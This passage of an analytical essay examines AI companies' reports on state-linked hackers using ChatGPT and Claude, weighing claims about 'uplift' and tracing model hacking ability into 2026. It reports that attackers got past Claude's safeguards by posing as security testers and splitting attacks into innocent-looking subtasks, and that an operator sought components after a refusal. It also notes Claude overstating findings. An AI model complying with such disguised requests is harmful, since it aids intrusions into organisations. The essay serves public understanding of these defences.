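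Such discoveries depend on hackers and propagandists continuing to use hosted models. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, published the day after OpenAI's June 2025 report, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called such reports a "brief window" because he expected threat actors to run their models locally by the following year. A year later, OpenAI was still catching Chinese-speaking users on ChatGPT. But it can count only the people who stayed, so its reports cannot show how many had moved to models of their own.

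## Whether the models gave the hackers anything new

At the end of the case study, OpenAI says it "found no evidence" that its models had given the users "novel capabilities or directions" beyond what they could have got from "multiple publicly available resources". This is probably correct, but providing new capabilities or directions is only one way a model can help a hacker.

### What the finding covers

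Researchers use the word "uplift" for what a model adds to a person's ability. Uplift can be a new capability, greater speed, larger scale or lower cost. OpenAI's finding covers only new capabilities, and the company does not say whether the users worked faster, handled more targets or needed fewer people.

A model can save hackers a lot of time even when it gives them no new capability. Suppose a hacker who can write a script by hand in three hours needs only half an hour with a model. Forty such scripts would take 20 hours instead of 120, a saving of two and a half working weeks. The savings in the June case may have been much smaller, and fixing a model's mistakes can take longer than writing the code by hand. OpenAI published nothing from which to estimate the time saved.

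The comparison with public resources also makes it hard for anything to count as new. Manuals, forums and free tools explain most common hacking techniques, so almost any answer that doesn't reveal an unknown flaw is already available somewhere. A beginner may still struggle to find the right page, understand it and adapt it to a particular machine, and a model can help with this. The comparison suits skilled hackers better, since a group like APT5, which has used flaws that manufacturers had not yet fixed, would gain little from advice that anyone could look up.

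OpenAI could read the prompts and answers, and it would probably have noticed a previously unknown exploit in an answer. It could not see what the users did with the answers afterwards, which limits what can be concluded from the lack of evidence. OpenAI is firmer about the less skilled Chinese operation in the same report, stating that the answers "did not provide details" unavailable elsewhere. The difference in wording may only be stylistic, but it is easier to be sure about the text of an answer than about a group's capabilities.

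Users can also combine answers. After a refusal, a Russian-speaking operator in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked for components instead, such as code that reads the passwords saved in a browser. The operator probably assembled them elsewhere. Each component might be public knowledge even if the finished program was new. If an operator uses several companies' models, each company may see only a few of the components.

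Even so, there is a good case for OpenAI's finding. Most of the tasks were routine, and both groups were skilled long before ChatGPT existed. Google had found much the same among Gemini users a few months earlier. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, but a neutral investigator would probably have reached it from the same list of activities. Only the requests about exploit payloads and disguising malware leave real doubt.

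### Speed in OpenAI's other cases

OpenAI did discuss speed elsewhere in the June report. The Russian-speaking developer who used a new account for each conversation was writing Windows malware, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep. The developer hid it in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a program that draws an aiming mark on screen for video game players. The malware was designed to exempt itself from Windows' built-in antivirus scans, steal passwords and login data from the browser, and alert the developer through Telegram.

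The developer often pasted code and error messages into ChatGPT and asked for fixes. OpenAI concluded that the developer was trying "to speed up" the work and that the malware's abilities were "not particularly novel". It did not estimate how much time the developer had saved, and saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

OpenAI made the same distinction in October 2025 about Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with two groups tracked by Proofpoint and Volexity. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They drafted phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and often asked the model to adjust the tone or swap in regional terms. They also worked on malware that would exchange encrypted messages with a control server.

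The users were competent but not especially careful. They discussed the finer points of encryption and then used a simple fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures. OpenAI concluded that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities" and that the users mainly wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". It listed fewer language errors, faster routine code and quicker adjustments when something failed as the likely benefits. Fewer language errors could matter a good deal in phishing, because clumsy wording is one sign of a fraudulent email.

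The October report repeated the sentence from the June case word for word, this time about the Russian-speaking operator who had asked for building blocks. Because the wording was reused, it is weaker evidence about any one group than a conclusion written for that case would be.

| Case | Report | OpenAI on new capabilities | OpenAI on speed or efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users linked to APT5 and APT15 | June 2025 | No evidence of any beyond public resources | No finding |
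| ScopeCreep | June 2025 | Malware "not particularly novel" | Developer tried to speed up the work |
| Fake applicants for remote IT jobs | June 2025 | No finding | Probably used AI at every step to be more efficient |
| Russian-speaking malware operator | October 2025 | Same sentence as for APT5 and APT15 | No finding |
| Korean-language malware developers | October 2025 | No evidence of any beyond what is public | No finding |
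| Chinese-language phishing and scripting | October 2025 | None | "Incremental efficiency" |

### Anthropic's case of November 2025

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more ambitious use of AI. A group that Anthropic calls Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, as an agent, a system that carries out actions and chooses the next one from the results. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

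The hackers got around Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and, once a person had approved it, using the exploit to get in. The person's part took two to ten minutes. People also picked the targets and decided which stolen data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

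Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check all of its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

One user in OpenAI's June case had been researching the automated penetration-testing loop, a simpler version of this arrangement. The group in Anthropic's case had a working system that connected Claude to a browser and to tools for scanning, running commands and analysing code, and used it to attack several targets at once. No public evidence links the two groups, but Anthropic made its discovery little more than three months after OpenAI's report.

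Some of the objections to OpenAI's account also apply to Anthropic's. Anthropic names no victims, publishes no indicators and gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. It bases the figure of 80 to 90 percent on the volume and timing of requests, but doesn't explain what it counts as a unit of work. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the attack software.

Hackers have automated scanning and password guessing for years, so it is also unclear how much of this was new. Anthropic acknowledges that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but says the advance was in coordinating them, which let a few people work at a scale that normally takes a large team. The report does not estimate how many of the 30 organisations the same people could have broken into without Claude, so how much Claude helped them is unknown.

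According to Anthropic, the group's own software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". So by its June standard, OpenAI might have judged a campaign with confirmed break-ins almost the same way as a few users asking for help with scripts.

### State hackers in 2026

Such campaigns still seemed unusual in March 2026, when Microsoft published a broader study, *AI as tradecraft*. It describes hackers using AI to speed up their work at every stage of an attack. Most used it to produce text, code or media, such as phishing messages, translations and debugged malware, according to a passage quoted by Fixed Intel. SecureWorld's summary of the study, *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon*, points out that people still chose the targets and objectives. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents, but not at scale, and it thought that poor reliability and the risk to the hackers'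 own operations were limiting wider use.

Two months later, Google described attackers using AI on an industrial scale. OpenAI's February 2026 report is less informative about state hackers because its cases involve scams, propaganda and approaches to individuals, and none involve breaking into networks. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so this does not show that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

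In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, a story for the security news site The Record. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Developers originally built these frameworks to help security teams test their own defences.

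The NCSC's conclusion about novelty was close to OpenAI's. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. But it warned that AI was helping attackers work faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost. It attributed the lower cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Attackers could by then obtain a ready-made version of the loop that one user was researching in 2025.

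### What the newest models can do in tests

The models have also improved since June 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold in the eighteen months after OpenAI's June report. Models released since the estimate have improved faster than it projected.

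AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted way in, so the models had to find their own.

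Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for each model:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before, and it goes well beyond the scripting help that made up most of the June 2025 case.

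The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how they perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-6 Astra did less well in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones.

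OpenAI's safeguards do not apply to open-weight models. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in the best models' performance.

Even without safeguards, the same model would help different groups in different ways. APT5 was breaking into well-protected equipment years ago, so a model might mainly help it attack more targets at a lower cost per attack. A group that had never broken into a hardened network would gain a new capability.

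None of this shows what the banned users gained in 2025. They used models from June 2025 or earlier, and how a model performed in November 2026 is no reason to think OpenAI misjudged those earlier models. But their case is a poor guide to what state hackers could gain now, and OpenAI's assessment of its own models has changed. Its highest risk level for hacking, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating.
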